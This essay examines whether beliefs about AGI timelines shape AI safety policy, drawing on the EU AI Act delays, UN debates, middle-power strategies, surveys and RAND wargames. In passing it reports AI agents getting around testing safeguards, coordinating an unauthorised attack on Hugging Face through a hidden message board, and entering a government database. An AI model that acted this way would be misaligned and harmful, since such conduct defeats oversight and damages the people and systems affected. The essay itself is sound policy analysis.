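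The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for particular uses of AI. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. Developers don't need permission to release a model, but the Commission can fine those that break the rules up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

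The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original duties would have begun. The dates in the table come from the original law and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including the most capable | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
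| Fines for developers of those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as surgical robots | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
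| At least one supervised testing scheme for AI in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or images of child abuse | None | 2 December 2026 |

The EU therefore delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the EU did not roll back anything already in force. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule in August 2026.

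These changes make von der Leyen's position less contradictory than it first appears. If AI is about to match human reasoning, the duties for the most capable models matter most, and the EU kept them. It delayed rules on hiring and credit software, which would be useful regardless of when or whether AGI arrives. Still, nothing in the officials' explanations suggests that they chose what to delay based on a timeline.

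### Why rules slipped while warnings grew

EU officials mostly gave economic reasons for the omnibus. When governments approved it in June 2026, Marilena Raouna, the Cypriot minister for European affairs, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*. In PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, one of Parliament's negotiators said the EU needed to support start-ups and make it easier to build AI in Europe.

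The AI changes were also part of a much wider campaign to simplify EU law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Commission had put forward ten simplification packages since February 2025, on subjects that included farming, chemicals and defence. The AI changes therefore need not reflect any particular view about AGI.

The high-risk rules were also delayed because official technical standards weren't ready. Companies can show that they comply with the rules by following these standards, but the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first one only in October 2026. Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, because the duties for general-purpose models went ahead without any, though developers of those models had the code of practice to follow.

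Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Her criticism supports a modest interpretation of the delay, since the EU postponed these rules but did not abandon them.

Britain was already prioritising growth before American pressure could explain it, since Kyle made his statement to the Commons a week before Trump took office. The bill was still only a promise then, and Trump's return gave ministers a new reason to delay it. If *The Guardian*'s account is right, American pressure, or the wish to avoid it, contributed to the delay. It may also have influenced Britain's refusal to sign in Paris, although the government gave other reasons.

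American pressure explains much less about the EU. On the day Vance spoke in Paris, von der Leyen promised less bureaucracy and a €200 billion investment plan. Bortoletto (2025), in *Von der Leyen's "European way" to artificial intelligence*, thought Brussels appeared to be aligning itself with Washington. But if the EU's main aim had been to please Washington, it would have delayed the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies, before the rules for credit scoring. American pressure also doesn't easily explain Britain's proposed clause, since most of the companies it would cover are American.

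Reynolds himself gave dependence on foreign models as the reason, and it concerns officials as well as ministers. Constantin reports that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator is created. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute in October as treading a "delicate path" while calls for regulation grew. Early access is valuable because it lets the institute tell the government what new models can do. For example, two of OpenAI's tools broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours.

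The fear of losing access is plausible, but the clearest case so far, Washington's twenty-day ban on Anthropic's best models in June 2026, did not involve a British or European law. A country can therefore avoid regulating AI and still lose access. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI* reports that von der Leyen told G7 leaders and technology executives, including Amodei, that it was in the "mutual interest" of the United States and the EU for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely. Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, disagrees with Reynolds and says Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU has done this for its own market, but that market has about 450 million people and is much harder for a company to abandon than Britain's, which has about 70 million.

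A shorter timeline could make a dependent country either more or less willing to regulate. Suppose access to frontier models is worth 10 units a year to Britain and a testing law would prevent harm worth 2. The law is then worthwhile if the chance that it makes Britain lose access is below 20%. If more powerful AI raised the value of access to 50 and the harm prevented to 5, the chance would have to be below 10%. If the harm prevented rose to 25 instead, any chance below 50% would be acceptable. Burnham's warnings suggest that the harm is growing quickly, while Reynolds emphasised what Britain would lose without the models.

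In September 2025, von der Leyen called European AI "crucial for our independence" and promised heavy investment in "gigafactories", large computing centres where start-ups can train models, according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. With competitive models of its own, Europe would be less vulnerable to an American threat to withhold access, but more European companies would ask for lighter rules.

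## States without leading AI companies, and the United Nations

Most countries have no company that could build AGI first, so they would give up little by accepting an international limit on frontier AI. Suppose the winner of a race gains 100 units, but the race brings a 5% chance of a catastrophe in which every country loses 200. A limit that ended the race would then spare each country an expected loss of 10. A country with a 1% chance of winning would give up an expected gain of 1 and should accept the limit, while a country with a 50% chance would give up 50 and should refuse, even if the two countries' leaders agree on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it is.

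If the stronger country sells chips only to countries that refuse the limit, and those chips are worth 15, the weaker country should switch to refusing too. A state that can't win may therefore favour common rules or seek good relations with states that can.

### France, South Korea, India and Canada

On 22 September 2026 President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that a global race to develop frontier models had already begun and that France intended to take part, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also wanted countries to be able to audit AI models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". France had announced €109 billion of mostly private AI investment at the Paris summit in February 2025. Yet the day after Macron's speech, his foreign minister told the Security Council that AI's abilities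 must not grow faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control them.

These positions are compatible, since a country that is behind can compete and still want those ahead to slow down. On 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies backed a declaration in Paris. They promised to check frontier models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong (Teige, *Finland's AI Safety Push*, 2026). They also called for advanced AI to be "widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026), which is in the interest of countries that buy their AI from abroad.

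South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, he recalled that the UN's founders had worried about "the emerging threat of nuclear weapons". A year later he warned the General Assembly mainly about inequality, and promised a global hub to apply AI to problems such as climate change and health. His government has sought both AI chips and AI regulation. In October 2025 Nvidia announced more than 260,000 chips for South Korea, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. A law in force since January 2026 requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks.

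Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said at the Paris summit in February 2025 that AI was developing at unprecedented scale and speed and people were adopting it even faster. He wanted countries to set standards together, but when he addressed the worry that machines might surpass people, he said that only humans hold the key to humanity's future. India subsidises computing power for its start-ups and supports models in Indian languages.

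India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit, which fits Modi's emphasis on use. Britain had called the first one, at Bletchley, the AI Safety Summit. Sam Altman, a guest in New Delhi, said early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away.

Canada's 2024 budget set aside 2 billion Canadian dollars for AI computing power and 50 million for a safety institute. In September 2026, Canada joined about 20 countries in calling for stronger oversight of AI, as the United States was rejecting regulation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

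All these statements count as undated, so they can't show whether an earlier date would have changed anyone's policy. They do show that governments in a weak position in AI don't all adopt the same policy. All four have sought computing power and supported some common standards, but France and Canada have emphasized the dangers more than India has.

### The Emirates and Singapore

The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are both small, rich and on good terms with the United States and China. Neither is likely to build AGI first, and the chip limits that Biden announced in January 2025 covered both. Their best-known AI policies, however, are very different.

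The United Arab Emirates has used investment and business deals to align itself with the United States, the leader in AI. In 2024 G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company, took a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. In May 2025, during a visit by Trump, the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, close to Goldman Sachs's 2026 estimate for all of Alibaba's data centres. Emirati state-backed investors have also put money into OpenAI and xAI.

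In April 2025, Singapore hosted researchers from American and Chinese institutions, who agreed on a list of AI safety research priorities known as the Singapore Consensus. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise the meeting, told WIRED that Singapore knows it will not build AGI and so wants the countries that will build it to talk to each other. Tegmark campaigns for AI safety and was describing Singapore's motive as an outsider, but his explanation fits the incentives of a state that would bear the risks of a race it could not win.

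Singapore hosts many data centres. In December 2023, the United Arab Emirates and Albania organised an informal Security Council meeting on AI, hate speech and disinformation, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025).

The difference between the Emirates and Singapore can be explained without assuming that their leaders hold different timelines. The Emirates have cheap energy, land and a lot of money to invest, all of which American AI companies want. Singapore has little land or spare electricity, but the United States and China are both willing to send their scientists there. What a state can offer the leading powers seems to matter more here than its distance from the frontier, which is about the same for both countries.

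### The call from Finland and Norway

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They warned that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks, and cited AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

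The signatories wanted mandatory testing of frontier models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They also wanted governments to share incident reports, and the body might have UN backing (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Counts of the signatories vary. The Finnish announcement (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries at launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister, while Stanciuc counts 21 countries and the European Commission.

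Most of these governments had little to lose from mandatory testing because few of the companies it would cover are theirs. That had been true for years, so the summer's incidents better explain why they acted in September 2026. As with Amodei and the Trump administration, the policy followed a visible failure, and the appeal included no date for AGI.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It assesses evidence but can't impose rules. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and other groups, with formal meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance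 Priority*.

The panel quickly took up loss of control. As the General Assembly opened in September 2026, the panel described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) notes that the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which made its own demands that week, including a halt to recursive self-improvement.

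Attention to AI at the UN grew quickly. The Center on International Cooperation, at New York University, notes that 128 of 194 speakers in the General Assembly's debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. António Guterres, in his farewell address as secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing" and proposed a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. Many other speakers were more concerned about access and inequality. President Lula of Brazil, for example, complained of a "race with no ethical boundaries" and blamed a handful of technology companies for bypassing the UN. The number of speakers who mentioned AI therefore measures interest in it rather than fear of it or belief in short timelines.

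### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, with Britain as chair. The meeting France called on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to get. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics.

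Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, briefed the ambassadors along with Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. The table combines their requests as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

| Speaker | Main requests |
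|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an incident; agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for sharing threats |
| Dario Amodei | A ban on using AI to make biological weapons; ways for states to verify each other's commitments; common tests and incident notices |
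| Clément Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents did; more open-source AI |

Press accounts of the speeches contain no year for AGI or superintelligence. Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Yet Altman had given a timeline of a couple of years in New Delhi, and eleven days before the speeches Amodei had written that rogue agents might take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. They may have judged that ambassadors would find a date easier to dispute than an attack that had already happened. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents in that attack over five days.

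The speakers disagreed about the causes of the danger. Bengio told the Council that the race between AI companies "is not a law of nature" and that the companies could slow down if they chose, although they often say that competition prevents it. Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the victim in July, warned against basing decisions on fear and science-fiction imagery. He thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. More equal access would also suit Hugging Face, because its business depends on openly shared models.

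All four wanted better incident reporting, and two days later Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for it. Reporting was probably the easiest request to accept because it does not affect the pace of development. The governments disagreed on stronger measures. Kratsios replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against "digital hegemony", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said the Council could not wait for a collapse before preparing collective defences, but he also warned against overregulation.

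The United States, which leads in AI, refused limits, while China and Liberia wanted a larger role for international rules, roughly as their positions in AI would predict. Russia, which has no leading AI company, fits this pattern less well. Its representative said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. Russia's general dislike of outside supervision seems to have mattered more than its weak position in AI.

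Russia, China and the United States can each veto a UN Security Council resolution, so the Council can't impose a limit on the two leading AI powers. Its meetings can still give other governments evidence and a place to organise.

### Can these states act together?

*Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, from the National University of Singapore's Asia Research Institute, puts its hope in a "reluctant coalition of middle-tier countries". The forum writer eva b offers a more detailed plan, arguing that most middle powers should jointly deter anyone, including a superpower, from developing superintelligence. Otherwise, they would depend on a superpower both to avoid extinction and to respect their sovereignty once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

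The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. Trade restrictions on outsiders would then make joining more attractive. The European Union and India together would roughly meet both thresholds, so the plan could start without a superpower. But India would have to treat superintelligence as a threat, and Modi's speech in Paris gave little sign of that.

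The main objection is that a coalition of middle powers would lack leverage. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* projects that five American technology companies will make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, much of it for AI. No such coalition can match that. The United States could also threaten to withhold chips or military protection from members, one at a time, until some left. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the group together, but they would make governments more reluctant to join.

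These countries also have leverage besides spending. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips use. A group that controlled these supplies could slow AI development in both the United States and China. But the machines contain American parts, and Washington has already persuaded the Dutch government to restrict sales to China, so using this power against the United States would be much harder than using it with American support. Aguirre suggests that countries exclude unsafe AI companies from their markets, which would work best for a market as large as the EU's.

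Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States could end up producing 99% of world output. It therefore wants countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States beat China and to bargain for guarantees in return. Both this plan and eva b's start from the fear that a superpower will use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, so that fear can lead a weak state either to assist the leader or to oppose it.

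Each plan has a weakness that gets worse as AGI comes closer. A coalition needs time to recruit members before its threats are credible. Guarantees are quicker to obtain, but an ally could do little to enforce them against a country with 99% of the world's output, which is the commitment problem Powell described. Allies would need to secure leverage before then, such as a stake in the data centres or control of parts that America could not replace.

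MIRI, an institute that seeks a halt to superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would start with the United States and China. MIRI's *Summary* describes an agreement between the two that other states would join later, with an executive council that might at first contain only those two. This avoids relying on states with little leverage over AI development, but gives them little say at the start. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would limit the computing power used in training and track chips to check compliance. In November 2025, MIRI thought the treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it then, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it.

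## Surveys, experiments and simulations

Researchers can study how timeline beliefs affect support for safety cooperation by showing similar people different AGI dates, asking experts for both their forecasts and their policy views, or putting officials in a simulated crisis. They cannot test the effect on leaders directly, for example by rerunning the 2026 summits with Trump expecting AGI in 2028 and then in 2050. Few studies have yet involved the people who make the decisions or asked about the policies those people control.

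### Showing the public different dates

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test. In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, whom they randomly divided into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. The texts were meant to differ only in the year "transformative AI" would arrive (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth group, the control, received no timeline.

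Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and rated how worried they were about losing work, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). They also gave their views on policies such as limits on automation and more money for AI research.

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally did not increase worry about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or job retraining. Taken together, the three groups that saw a date were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption. In three earlier experiments,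 described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), Zhang also found that warnings about automation did not increase support for preparing workers for it.

These results rule out large effects better than small ones. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, a comparison between two groups of that size would reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points but would often miss a rise in support from 50% to 53%.

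It is also unclear how many readers believed the date they saw. Menon and Zhang said that people "don't dramatically revise their expectations" even when told that human-level AI could be a few years away. If a text convinced one reader in ten that AI is much closer, and each of those readers became 20 percentage points more likely to support a policy, average support would rise by only 2 points, which this experiment would probably miss. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of showing readers a date than about the effect of believing it.

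Leaders may respond differently from these participants, who read one short text. A president can question the forecasters, watch a demonstration and return to the subject every week. Leaders also decide on matters the experiment left out, such as testing frontier models, selling chips and negotiating with rivals. Retraining does nothing to prevent loss of control, so someone who came to expect AGI in two years could reasonably keep the same opinion of retraining. But leaders must also consider their allies, donors and past statements, which could make them even harder to persuade than the public.

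The findings apply more directly to the pressure that voters put on leaders. They suggest that politicians should not expect short AI timelines to create public support for new AI rules. That conclusion may be out of date, since in March 2024 AI had not yet solved a Millennium Prize problem or attacked a company's computers, and a two-year forecast might convince more people now.

A new version of the experiment could use questions closer to AI safety. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measured support for slowing AI with three statements, each rated from 1 to 7. One statement opposed regulation that slows AI and was scored in reverse, which makes people who agree with everything less likely to look like strong supporters. The study separately measured support for bans on AGI smarter than humans, very large data centres and sentient AI. None of these questions deals with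 holding back a rival, so a study of racing would need others.

### What experts expect and what they want

Surveys of experts usually record either forecasts or policy views, seldom both. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came close to combining them. Field surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, mostly academics, and defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The main question about timing was when people should build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible". The answers therefore show respondents' preferences, but not when they expected AGI to arrive.

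Respondents who wanted AGI sooner were less worried about it. They tended to believe that people had overstated the catastrophic risks and that future AI would be a tool without goals of its own. On a five-point scale, those who wanted AGI "soon" gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it.

One of Field's statements, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", does concern when AGI will arrive. About 42% agreed, and agreement was highly correlated with other beliefs about AI. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about danger, so an expert who fears AGI but doesn't expect it until 2060 would disagree, as would one who welcomes AGI and expects it next year.

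AI safety researchers rejected the statement much more firmly than academics did (an average of 1.86 against 3.18). They were also more inclined to think that existing methods could produce AGI (3.57 against 2.40). This fits the idea that people who think AGI is within reach worry about it more. However, the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship on AI risk, and they may have chosen the field because they were already worried.

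Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents read one of four texts, chosen at random. One was an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's essay, a vivid scenario set in the near future, and another was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI. Opinions changed little, and by about the same amount whichever text people read. Only 87 people remained at that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. At least two respondents rejected predicting AI by extending past trends, so here too the short timeline may not have persuaded readers.

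The largest surveys are mostly about forecasts. The AI Impacts survey covers danger as well as dates, and Field notes that about 40% of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. But an estimate of danger doesn't show which policies a person supports. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts gave AI a 30% chance or less of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved one the next year. A link between timelines and policy views measured in 2025 could have changed since then.

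The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide better evidence. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers (*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The institute asked them about AGI timelines in its eighth round, published in June 2026. In the ninth, it asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). Anyone with access to individual answers could check whether members with shorter timelines also expect more danger. The answers would not show which policies members support, because an executive may expect a government to restrict a model while lobbying to prevent it.

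*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, has a similar limit because its subject was AI's economic effects, not safety rules or treaties. It reports the views of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, skilled forecasters and the public, gathered between October 2025 and February 2026. The economists and AI experts expected AI to be significantly more capable by 2030, which is useful evidence about the expected pace of AI.

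Foreign policy specialists are closer to government than most AI researchers. The Council on Foreign Relations asked 350 of them who would have frontier AI by 2035 and how the world would govern it. More than 80% expected fragmented governance, and only 5% thought that regulators, courts and other domestic institutions would keep up with AI. Respondents considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules.

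CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, listed events such as the nationalisation of a leading AI company and asked experts how much each would change their estimates if it happened within three years. CFR's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports that more than 70% thought a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent. The result for accidents is more informative, since a treaty would make governance more coherent almost by definition. It also fits the changes of course by Amodei and the Trump administration in 2026. Only 9% thought an accident would matter little, compared with 35% for protests against AI.

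These answers are also predictions, and specialists may not want the outcome they expect. One who expects fragmented governance, for example, may badly want a treaty.

Chinese experts' opinions mostly reach outsiders through speeches, interviews and papers, which are poor evidence of how common a view is. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China the same questions about the risks and how best to address them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but perhaps some unexpected agreement between the two countries' experts. Adding a question about when each expert expects AGI would take little effort and would allow the first part of such a comparison. Anonymity would matter more in China, where an expert who favours a slowdown disagrees with official policy.

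### Collected statements from the United States and China

Without a joint survey, researchers can compare what people in China and the United States have published. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected statements from officials, scientists and company experts. They began their Chinese search with 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, and found further keywords in the results, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin translated statements that had no English version. They searched for US statements in a similar way, focusing on policymakers and testimony to government bodies.

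They found concern about intelligence explosions and loss of control in both China and the United States. Computer scientists at Peking University had written that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic. A Chinese standards committee told providers of generative AI to be cautious about models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. US Representative Don Beyer said that even a one in a thousand chance of human extinction was too much to ignore, and four US senators asked congressional committees to work out how likely AGI was and how dangerous it would be.

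The collection also shows that officials differ in what they mean by a safe model. Unlike American statements, the same Chinese standards list subversion of the socialist system among the main risks and require providers to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

Wasil and Durgin searched only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks or other threats to safety and security, and they say they did not aim to be systematic. Their collection therefore shows that some experts in both countries are worried, but not what share. It also can't show whether worried experts have shorter timelines than unworried ones, because it leaves out the unworried ones. Few of the statements mention timing, though Bengio told the Senate that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years", and a joint statement by Chinese and Western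 scientists spoke of catastrophic risks "within our lifetimes".

The collection's choice of speakers also matters. Bengio, who works in Montreal, appears on the American side because he testified in Washington. Most of the Chinese warnings come from scientists, while the official documents deal more with content, access to AI and the role of the United Nations. Reading the collection as a comparison of two governments would make the Chinese government look more worried about AGI than its leaders' statements justify.

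To test the effect of timelines, researchers could start with a fixed list of people and collect everything they said about AI over several years, including remarks that dismissed the danger. They could then record each speaker's timeline, estimate of the danger and preferred policy separately, and see which changed first.

### Simulated races and crises

In the tabletop simulation game Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as AI becomes more powerful. They decide what to research and how to treat their rivals. Facilitators who looked back on 43 games over four years described AI races as destabilising. International agreements came up repeatedly, as did the difficulty of making them last.

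This account rests on facilitators' experience, so it is better evidence of how races and agreements can develop than of how often each occurs. The designers also want to teach players about catastrophic risks, which may make the players more cautious than a real cabinet. Players' research choices help determine when advanced AI appears, so when a game has both early AGI and a fierce race, the race may have brought AGI forward rather than the short timeline causing the race.

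Organisers can also assign beliefs to players. In one AI Futures tabletop scenario, an unusually worried and competent American government leads an international pause, and humanity easily kept control in a game of this kind. In another game, China was the worried and competent government, while the other players acted as the organisers expected them to in reality. The AI systems won easily, partly because China has less leverage than the United States. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that which government holds a belief may matter as much as the belief itself.

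RAND has run the largest programme of this kind. By October 2025 it had held 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. That is about 13 players a session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that it has since run hundreds of simulations. Players usually act as senior officials who must advise the president on a sudden crisis.

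The scenario most relevant to timelines is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two stages. First, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

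All the participants faced the same news but gave opposite advice. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold China back. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. This is consistent with the idea that a short timeline can become a reason to negotiate rather than race when people perceive a danger.

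Participants' advice also depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The 12 months was China's goal in the scenario, and participants had to judge whether it was realistic. The game therefore did not give everyone the same timeline, and participants may have differed in more than their view of the danger.

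Six sessions are too few to estimate how often real officials would race or seek a deal. Players also arrive with opinions, and those who already favour an agreement with China may emphasise safety because it supports their case.

In several other RAND games, the danger has already arrived:

- **Robot Insurgency:** in four sessions, players acting as the president's top security officials respond to rogue AI agents (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).
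- **Viral Uplift:** in ten sessions with 119 participants, including senior officials, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).
- **European exercises:** in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials per session play cabinet members in a crisis caused by AI (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

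The people in these exercises are much closer to power than Menon and Zhang's participants. But a minister can respond to a pandemic or a cyberattack without any opinion about AGI, so the exercises are better suited to studying how people react to danger than how they react to a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

### Separating the date from the danger

A simple survey can make timelines seem to affect support for cooperation when they do not. Suppose 50 experts have short timelines and 50 have long ones, and that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second think AI is very dangerous. Whatever their timelines, 80% of the worried experts support a treaty, compared with 30% of the others. Support will then be 60% among experts with short timelines and 40% among those with long ones, even though timelines make no difference among equally worried experts.

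Comparing only experts who are equally worried would make the gap disappear, but it could also hide a real effect. If some experts are worried because they think AGI will arrive before anyone can make it safe, their timelines influence their policy views through that worry. A single survey can't distinguish this from a general pessimism that produces both beliefs. Surveying the same people every few months would show whether their timelines or their fears changed first, though a striking new model could change both at once.

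Public statements are worse evidence of timeline beliefs than surveys, because a scientist who wants a treaty may talk about extinction without mentioning that they don't expect advanced AI until 2060.

Menon and Zhang randomly assigned the dates people saw, so existing differences between people with short and long timelines should not explain the results. But the date may also change how dangerous AGI seems. Readers may find an early AGI more frightening or, as with the 2060 group, worry more about a distant date that they find credible. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary both the date and the danger. Some participants would read that AGI is likely in two years and others in twenty, and half of each group would also read about a model that had escaped its developer's control. Researchers would then need to check that the texts had changed what people believed.

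RAND could do the same with officials. Suppose evidence of an escape raised the share of groups that recommend a deal with China from 50% to 75%. About 58 sessions with the evidence and 58 without it would be enough to detect that increase reliably. If half of each set used an early date and half a late one, the same 116 sessions could test for an equally large effect of the date. RAND already runs simulations on this scale, but it can't simply pool past sessions because their scenarios differ in much more than the date and the danger.
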